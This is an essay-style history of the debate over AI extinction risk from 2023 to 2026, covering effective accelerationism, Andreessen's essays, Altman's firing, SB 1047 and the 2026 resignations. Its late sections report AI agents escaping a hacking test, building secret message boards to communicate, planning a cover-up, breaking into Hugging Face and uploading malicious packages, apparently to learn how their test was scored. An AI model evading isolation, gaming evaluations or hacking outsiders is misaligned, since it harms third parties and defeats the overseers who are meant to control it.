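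The same evidence about AI's abilities should affect people's estimates of doom very differently. Suppose two people both thought in 2023 that there was a 10% chance of extremely powerful AI within their lifetimes, and both now put it at 90%. One thinks such an AI would have a 2% chance of killing everyone, and the other thinks 50%. If nothing else could kill everyone, the first person's estimate of doom rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, and the second's from 5% to 45%. They now disagree about doom much more than before, even though their forecasts of powerful AI changed by the same amount.

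They would need evidence about control to settle the rest of the disagreement. The magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked in September 2026, in a post that Phillips quotes, how AI would kill literally everyone. Pessimists usually answer with a sequence in which an AI copies itself to other computers, gets money, and then hires people or takes over laboratories and weapons. By September 2026, AI agents had shown that they could break into other people's computers against explicit instructions, but not that they could carry out the rest of the sequence or keep control while people tried to stop them.

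### Attention for present harm

The complaint that talk of doom distracts from present harms is the hardest to judge from the conduct of executives or AI systems, because it is about where everyone else directs their attention. Two American left-wing publications took opposite sides on 14 September 2026. In The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

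Hendrycks had answered the complaint when he published the extinction statement. He listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent risks too, and said societies can manage several risks at once. Survey experiments have since found little sign that warnings of extinction make ordinary readers care less about present harm. Some measures would also help with both present harm and the risk of extinction. The pause letter called for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for companies whose AI causes harm, and Gebru and her colleagues wanted much the same transparency and accountability.

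Readers can worry about several problems at once more easily than a government office with a fixed budget can work on them. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after a summer of warnings about extinction. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Phillips cites the institute's move from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks as a sign that credible people take the danger seriously. Gebru, who became known for measuring bias, could cite the same move as an example of what she had warned about.

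## Doomers against accelerationists, mid-2023 to 2025

The warnings of spring 2023 angered people who also expected AI to become very powerful but wanted it to happen sooner. Some of them called themselves effective accelerationists, and they called their opponents "doomers" and "decels". Over the next year and a half, reporters explained the firing of a chief executive, two resignations and a California bill as battles between the two camps. Court testimony and other records only partly support that account.

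### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is slightly older than ChatGPT. Four people writing under pseudonyms announced it in an online newsletter in May 2022. The name was a jab at effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that had funded much of the research on AI risk. The best known of the four called himself Beff Jezos. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay in *The New Atlantis*, he admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

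The founders set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from physics:

1. The laws of thermodynamics favour arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up, which is why life exists and spreads.
2. Intelligence helps living things to find more energy, so these laws favour intelligence too.
3. A market is also a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whatever proves useful, and no regulator understands the economy well enough to do better.
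4. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The fourth step doesn't follow, because a law about what tends to happen doesn't establish what people should want. A reader made this point in a comment on the *Notes*, with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body will provide nutrients for other living things. If the universe does have such a tendency, regulators are part of it too.

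For the third step, the founders cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population adapts faster when its members vary more in fitness. If ten companies try ten methods and nine fail, everybody can copy the one that worked, whereas a regulator who makes all ten use the same method may prevent the discovery. But this works only if failures mostly harm those who fail. If each experiment carried a 1% chance of killing everyone, a hundred independent experiments would carry a chance of about 63%, so more variety would increase the danger. The argument for leaving AI to the market therefore depends on the assumption that no single mistake can be fatal to everyone, which the pessimists deny.

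The *Notes* also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that the future need not belong to humans. The founders weren't worried that machines without consciousness would take over, because they expected conscious minds to outcompete them. Like the young Yudkowsky, they assumed that whatever won would be good.

The movement defined its opponents more clearly than its programme. Fortune (2023) explained "decel", short for "decelerationist", as a word for anyone the accelerationists thought was hindering progress, especially people who wanted to slow AI for safety's sake. Verdon was harsher in the *Forbes* article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, saying doomers "are instrumental to forces of evil and civilizational decline". Yet he and another founder, Bayeslord, repeatedly said they supported work on alignment. Bayeslord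 called it valuable "reliability engineering" but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

Well-known investors, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, publicly identified with effective accelerationism by adding "e/acc" to their online profiles. The musician Grimes warned the movement's founders that they were frightening people at non-profits into demanding regulation. In an informal Twitter poll that The New Atlantis describes, effective accelerationists divided about evenly between left and right.

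### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen helped create the first widely used web browser and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. A week after the extinction statement, a16z published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He promised that AI would improve nearly everything people care about. In *3 reasons why VC billionaire Marc Andreessen thinks ‘A.I. is quite possibly…*, Shin (2023) summarised his prediction that every child would have an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", and every scientist and political leader would have an AI assistant. Andreessen also said AI would help people cure diseases, deal with climate change and make fewer deadly mistakes in war.

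He also promised more jobs and higher wages. He argued that people who fear for jobs wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work. In his account, machines make goods cheaper, customers spend what they save on something else, and new industries hire the workers who lost their jobs. He thought this would happen even if AI replaced all existing labour. Past machines did work roughly this way, but they could do only some of what people do. If an AI can also do the new jobs, and does an hour's accounting for a dollar, employers have little reason to pay an accountant more than a dollar for that hour. Goods would become plentiful, as he argued, but people might not earn enough to buy them.

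In the essay, Andreessen used the word "doomer" broadly, applying it to people who fear that AI will kill everyone, people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and "automation-kills-jobs doomers". He accused both AI safety experts and AI ethicists of being "paid to be doomers". This gave the present-harms critics the same label as the people whose talk of extinction they had called hype that spring.

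Andreessen explained the warnings with an economist's story about Prohibition. Baptists wanted the United States to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could then sell alcohol illegally. In his version, sincere believers in killer AI give companies a moral argument for rules that would keep out competitors. He counted people paid to criticize AI among the bootleggers. By the same test, Andreessen had a financial interest in opposing regulation because he invested in AI companies, but he also wrote that he should answer the arguments on their merits.

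Andreessen's main answer was that an AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". Arthur Samuel and John Searle had made much the same argument, with the same weakness. Andreessen more fairly asked what observation would prove the pessimists wrong, and said that they mostly didn't answer. The same question could be asked about his own claim that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Nobody could report the result if a prediction of extinction came true, but researchers can test parts of the pessimists' argument, such as whether a trained system tries to avoid being switched off.

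He did accept one danger, that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He thought a ban would require intolerable surveillance because anyone can learn to build AI, and that governments should instead enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win the AI race.

His second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), appeared on 16 October. It names Jezos first among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the manifesto as a formal statement of a position already popular among technology executives and Twitter jokers. But Andreessen insisted that humans would always be the masters of technology and that machines work for them, while the e/acc founders did not mind if nonhuman minds succeeded humanity.

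In a section called "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that "our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He then says that society has been subjected to a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He attributes such ideas to resentment. This lets him treat people who expected extinction and people who checked a bank's software for bias as one group, without answering the arguments of either.

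### What a delay costs

The manifesto's most quoted claim is that slowing AI "will cost lives", and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and few people were. The pause letter did not cover most AI research, and even Yudkowsky had written that he might exempt systems trained only to solve problems in biology, though he would drop the exemption if it complicated a ban. Andreessen could reply that general systems may be the ones that find the cures, in which case stopping them would also delay medicine.

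So the size of the loss matters, as it did in the dispute over self-driving cars. If advanced AI could prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily think a year of safety research would do that, but someone who puts it at 0.1% could not, since even removing the risk entirely would save only eight million lives on average.

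If letting people die by delaying a cure is "murder", then so is exposing people to a danger they did not accept. By that standard, an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone counts as 80 million expected deaths, even before it has done anything.

Pessimists reply that a delay does less harm than an irreversible loss, because people who wait can still go ahead later. The reply is sound for humanity as a whole, but it is little help to a patient who dies during the delay. A temporary delay can also last much longer than anyone intended. Andreessen's example was nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand American nuclear plants by 2000, and the country never built them. Many pessimists agree with him about nuclear power but think people should treat AI differently, because a failed reactor cannot kill everyone.

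Some people were enthusiastic about technology in general but worried about AI. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen with an essay in favour of "d/acc", where the "d" stood mainly for defence. He put his P(doom) at about 10%, and wanted people to speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that mostly help attackers. Andreessen had also recommended defensive uses of AI, but the two disagreed about whether defence would keep up if nobody deliberately prioritised it.

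### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

The directors explained so little that other people guessed at their motive, and many concluded that doomers were trying to stop an accelerationist. That theory had some basis. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and a third, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was openly worried about superintelligence. OpenAI was also a non-profit whose directors owed their duty to humanity, not investors. But Altman had signed the extinction statement in May and had teased Jezos on Twitter that nobody could out-accelerate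 him, so he could have passed for either a doomer or an accelerationist.

Emmett Shear, whom the board briefly put in charge, was himself worried about extinction, but he wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development.

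The directors testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner said there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", Reuters reported. In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, he had accused Altman of setting executives against one another. He later signed the employees' letter for Altman's return because he feared the company would collapse. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, complained that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

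Safety was one reason the directors cared about Altman's honesty. McCauley testified that they doubted they could trust what he told them, at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A director could hold that view whether they wanted OpenAI to build powerful AI or to stop. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI against Musk (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but Musk was suing over what had become of the charity he helped to found, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

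### Two resignations

Sutskever and Jan Leike had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024, and the company broke up the team.

Sutskever left politely, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike was blunter, writing that his team had been struggling for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". To those who saw a contest between doomers and accelerationists, the doomers had now lost the fight that began in November.

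The two men's next moves do not fit that story. Within two weeks Leike joined Anthropic, which was competing with OpenAI to build the most capable models. In June Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence. Neither man had asked anyone to stop, and both wanted to build very powerful AI under people they trusted to be careful, which is also what Altman said he was doing.

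Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, fit the label better. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI dropped such agreements after they became public, and he kept the shares.

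### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which three of the largest AI companies later opposed. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have had to write safety plans, test for such dangers, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have protected employees who reported problems.

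Opponents called it a doomer bill, partly because the Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of its sponsors. The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group that also campaigned against biased algorithms, and Economic Security California, which was concerned about the power of large companies. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members were mainly worried about digital copies of themselves, also supported it.

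The opposition was just as mixed. Andreessen's firm campaigned against the bill, but so did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and several other Democrats in Congress, who were probably not all accelerationists. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt universities, small companies and open models, which anyone can download and change. Their strongest argument was that a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers or foresee what strangers will do with them. Wiener accepted part of this, and by August the duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. The bill also made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result.

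The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest models. Smaller ones could prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether people were using a model for anything risky.

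A cost threshold is crude, but dangerous new abilities usually appear first in the most expensive models. Covering small models too would have burdened the small companies that the bill's critics wanted to protect. Newsom had another reason, which did not depend on his views about extinction. At a conference earlier that month, he worried about a "chilling effect" on an industry in which California led the world.

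### The argument over the word

By the time of the veto, news reports commonly used the word "doomer". The New Yorker's *OK DOOMER* (2024), a play on the put-down "OK boomer", profiled the researcher Katja Grace and her friends in Berkeley, where people who feared AI met at dinner parties. Many of the people it described disliked the word "doomer".

Their main objection to the word "doomer" was that it turns a belief into an identity. New evidence could change a statement like "Given the evidence I have seen, I think AI will probably kill us," but "I am a doomer" sounds more like membership of a tribe, and a person who changes her mind then has to leave her friends. Isaac King complained that the word also invites dismissal. Its meaning varied even among those who used it most. One pessimist had assumed that it meant a P(doom) above 80%, but when he asked around at a party, he found that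 other people had different definitions. He suggested that people who meant this should say "people who think doom is more than 80% likely" instead. This takes longer to say, but he thought that making it slightly harder to talk about people might encourage everyone to talk about ideas.

Defenders of the word "doomer" answered that no other was as clear. "AI safety" had come to include work on biased or offensive chatbots, which is why Yudkowsky proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name few people could use seriously. "AI pessimist" would include Gebru and Bender, who were fierce critics of the doomers. Stating someone's probability of doom also leaves out part of what people mean by "doomer", which often includes views about how AI will develop and what governments should do. One defender complained that he had to choose between an inaccurate term and a rude one, and he chose the rude one.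 Others pointed out that pessimists had started calling their opponents "AI risk deniers", which also discouraged calm discussion.

Some people at organisations that fund or conduct safety research used "doomer" among themselves without meaning it as an insult. Others adopted it as a joke or out of defiance. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, calls himself a doomer and hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*. The word is useful when speakers say what claim they mean by it, as Shapira does. It did the most damage when writers used it instead of finding out what people thought, as in stories about Altman's dismissal.

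### Vance in Paris

Andreessen and his business partner endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, partly because they objected to the Biden administration's policy on AI. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit of governments in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which had been the subject of the first such summit, in Britain in 2023. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

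Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should wonder whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Andreessen had made the same argument with his story about bootleggers. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

It was a defeat for the pessimists, though Vance was not a pure accelerationist. He said in the same speech that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", and he promised that AI would make workers more productive, not replace them. In May he told an interviewer that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. In one version of it, a race between American and Chinese companies ends with AI killing nearly everyone.

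### A book and a proposed ban

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for the general public. The title is their main claim, where "it" means a superintelligence made with anything like present methods and understanding.

Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweet things because sweet foods were full of energy. People later invented sweeteners with no energy. Similarly, they argue, training might give an AI desires that produce good behaviour in training but very different behaviour once it has new options. The rest is Yudkowsky's familiar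 case that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be fatal and that people would get only one attempt. He and Soares again call for an international halt, with powerful computer chips under supervision.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke recommended it. Reviewers were divided. *The Guardian* found it clear but hard to accept. *New Scientist* said in its headline that AI was not going to kill us all, and a critic in *The Atlantic* called people who spread such fears the industry's "useful idiots".

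The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who takes the risk seriously, made a more useful criticism. He thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because evolution had no foresight and could not examine a brain, while developers can test a system, look inside it and train it again. He also thought the book relied on a sudden jump in ability, whereas if AI improves gradually, people can learn from failures that don't kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a weak system reveal little about one strong enough to escape. They give good reasons to expect that training will produce some unintended goals. Their case that every such goal must be fatal is less convincing, and the certainty in the book's title depends on that second claim.

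On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This was a bolder demand than the six-month pause of 2023, and more precise about what would end it. It had the old difficulty that nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins.

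Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Steve Wozniak signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of the leading AI companies, three of whom had signed the extinction statement, did not. People could sign the new statement out of fear of extinction, distrust of large companies or concern for workers, so the signatories did not form a camp with a common theory. But their range made it hard to dismiss opposition to superintelligence as the view of a few people in Berkeley.

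### After GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, disappointing many people who had expected a great leap. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, who also complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", wrote that the doomers had been wrong to predict that one company's model would improve itself and leave the others behind. The leading models, he wrote, were all about equally good.

He had a point against one version of the story, which Robin Hanson had doubted since 2008. Events that year also counted against anyone who had told the public that superintelligence was two years away. But most arguments for catastrophe do not depend on a particular date. Someone who gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2050, and a 40% chance of ending in disaster if it arrived, would have a P(doom) of 20% for 2030 and 36% for 2050. If GPT-5 persuaded her to lower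 the chances of arrival to 25% and 85%, her P(doom) would fall to 10% for 2030 but only to 34% for 2050.

That is roughly how the pessimists reacted. In December *MIT Technology Review* published an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who had interviewed about 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Toner. Most of them now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and one, Jeffrey Ladish, thanked God for the extra time. They still thought the danger was real, and Russell said his case had never been about imminence.

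Lovely chose people who were already committed to the cause, so their continued confidence is not evidence that they were right. Toner was more critical of her own side, worrying that aggressive forecasts would damage everyone's credibility when the dates passed. The disappointment over GPT-5 was a poor guide to what would come next. Less than a year after its release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

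## Pessimism moves into national politics, 2026

In September 2026 a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Within a week, American senators on the right and the left had responded, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for years, but this resignation came after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real companies, and when many Americans were already angry about data centres.

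### From a quiet resignation to the attack on Hugging Face

Mrinank Sharma, who worked on Anthropic's safeguards team, resigned in February, warning that "the world is in peril". His post drew about a million views in two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but politicians paid it little attention.

The summer's incidents began inside OpenAI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026) dates the agents' first breakouts to May. The agents were active on the internet by June and hacking other companies by July. In late July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face.

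The incident proved worse than it had first appeared when METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been involved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, was among the outside investigators OpenAI had brought in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they had built secret message boards to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. According to Futrelle's description of the 91-page report, the agents planned both the break-in and a cover-up, and left tens of thousands of messages recording what they had done. METR thought their main aim was to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

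Pessimists had long argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to seek access and resources. The agents' behaviour fits that argument well, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face and they did so in pursuit of something as mundane as a scoring method. But they showed no superhuman intelligence and were poor at hiding their actions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and she feared that later swarms would cover their tracks. Her percentage is a judgement, because nobody knows how hard the rest of the way would be.

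Anthropic disclosed four similar but smaller incidents in which its agents had hacked outsiders, and Meta disclosed one. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a library of code that programmers worldwide rely on. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

Sceptics could accept all these facts and still reject the pessimists' conclusion. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses another OpenAI agent, which broke into an Australian Medicare portal. Korman argued that the real danger is mundane, and that the companies make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. On this view, the companies should secure their computers as any careful business would. Pessimists want that too, but they doubt it will be enough once agents are better at breaking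 into computers than people are at defending them.

### More than a thousand employees ask for a brake

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and more joined over the next day. The signatories wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let everyone "deliberately pace" the work.

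The signers wanted a way to slow AI down but were not yet asking anyone to use it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan for a slowdown, though he didn't know whether one would ever be necessary. Much of the press missed the distinction. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from CNN's news service, reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI down.

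These signatories were harder to dismiss as outsiders than any before them. They included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reproduced a count of the signatures from the first evening:

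| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The staff figures include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Still, about 96% of the staff at these companies had not signed by that evening. Some surely disagreed, while others may have been cautious or busy.

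Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thought the letter was decent but "softpedaling". Its first sentence says that AI could help create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers saying that a bridge could greatly improve commutes but that this was not guaranteed, when they actually disagreed about whether its chance of collapse was nearer 10% or 90%. The authorities would close such a bridge at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence was weak but defended the vagueness, because a blunter letter would have lost many of the important signatories. The 2023 extinction statement reflected a similar choice.

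### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in training a language model. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving, in seven posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and denied that such talk was a "marketing stunt".

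His argument was more careful than that line suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. In his account, people at the companies could see the danger but carried on because they expected a less careful competitor to win if they stopped. He thought private companies should not make this decision alone, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

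Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, answered within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He thought the company was doing what it could, but admitted that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account, and one called it "broadly accurate".

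Critics questioned Coxon's experience and the publicity around his resignation. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), was surprised that he could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had indeed joined Anthropic only that summer, but he had done the same kind of work at OpenAI for most of the three years. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, saw an apparently coordinated effort to publicise the resignation. There was certainly some preparation. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within a quarter of an hour. People who resign with a message often arrange publicity, and doing so has no bearing on whether Hubinger was telling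 the truth about his own beliefs.

### Why this warning spread

| Resignation | Views of the main post |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | 173 million by 25 September |

Coxon's post drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's. Leike had been far more senior and had said much the same, so neither seniority nor the message explains the difference.

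Lichtenberg offers two explanations. The first is anger at data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Several polls found that Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. In the first three months of the year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried that they would raise electricity bills. Someone who is furious about a data centre near her home may share a post that embarrasses the industry, whatever she thinks about extinction.

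His second explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Chance can determine which of several similar posts starts a cascade. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 173 million views are no better evidence of danger than Sharma's one million, and they aren't evidence against it either.

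The summer's attacks are a third explanation, and perhaps the simplest. Sharma's warning in February was about what AI might do, but by September people had read about 1,200 agents plotting on secret message boards. Hubinger's reply is a fourth, since paddo argues that the thread spread because Coxon's own colleagues confirmed it. All four changed between February and September, and one viral post is not enough to separate their effects. But anger at data centres doesn't easily explain why politicians began to talk about superintelligence, when they could have gone on talking about electricity bills.

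Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk from AI "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

### Amodei's proposal

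On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for his change of mind about speed. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. I. J. Good had imagined this in 1959, and Amodei said it was now starting to happen across the industry, including at his own company. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that in six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

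He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may improve, with help from governments where competition law would forbid such a deal.
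3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei had not signed the 2023 pause letter and still thought it had made little sense. The models of that time could hardly act or deceive, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now the models were a "gold mine" for such research, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Shane Legg had made a similar point in 2008.

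Sam Altman supported the proposal that weekend. He wrote that pacing would be well worth its drawbacks and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk, whose AI company was by then part of SpaceX, also responded favourably. Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He and Coxon agreed about the danger, but Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on more capable models, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

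Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thought that Amodei was sincere but that nobody should trust him with the job. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei, whose company Anthropic was about to sell shares on the stock market, was "not worried enough to delay going public". His best argument concerned the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. The government requires banks to have those supervisors and can fine the banks. Karpf also asked who would pay evaluators to sit among employees who start at around $400,000 a year. He expected evaluators earning a fifth of that to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and he thought evaluators paid properly by the companies' own funders would not be independent. He thought the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's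 books before Enron collapsed.

Karpf was less fair in saying that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, because the essay asked governments to make the first step compulsory. Some people were also going through Karpf's revolving door in the other direction, from AI companies to evaluators. That same weekend, one researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind announced that they were leaving to work for METR. But until a law requires companies to give evaluators access, companies that grant it can also withdraw it.

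### "The whole thing is a hoax"

President Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on his social network. In a post reproduced in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called the idea that AI would seize control of the world or wipe out humanity "a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

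That day, President Trump phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia while Huang was giving an interview on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over." *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Trump also praised data centres for making people and states wealthy, and compared AI to oil.

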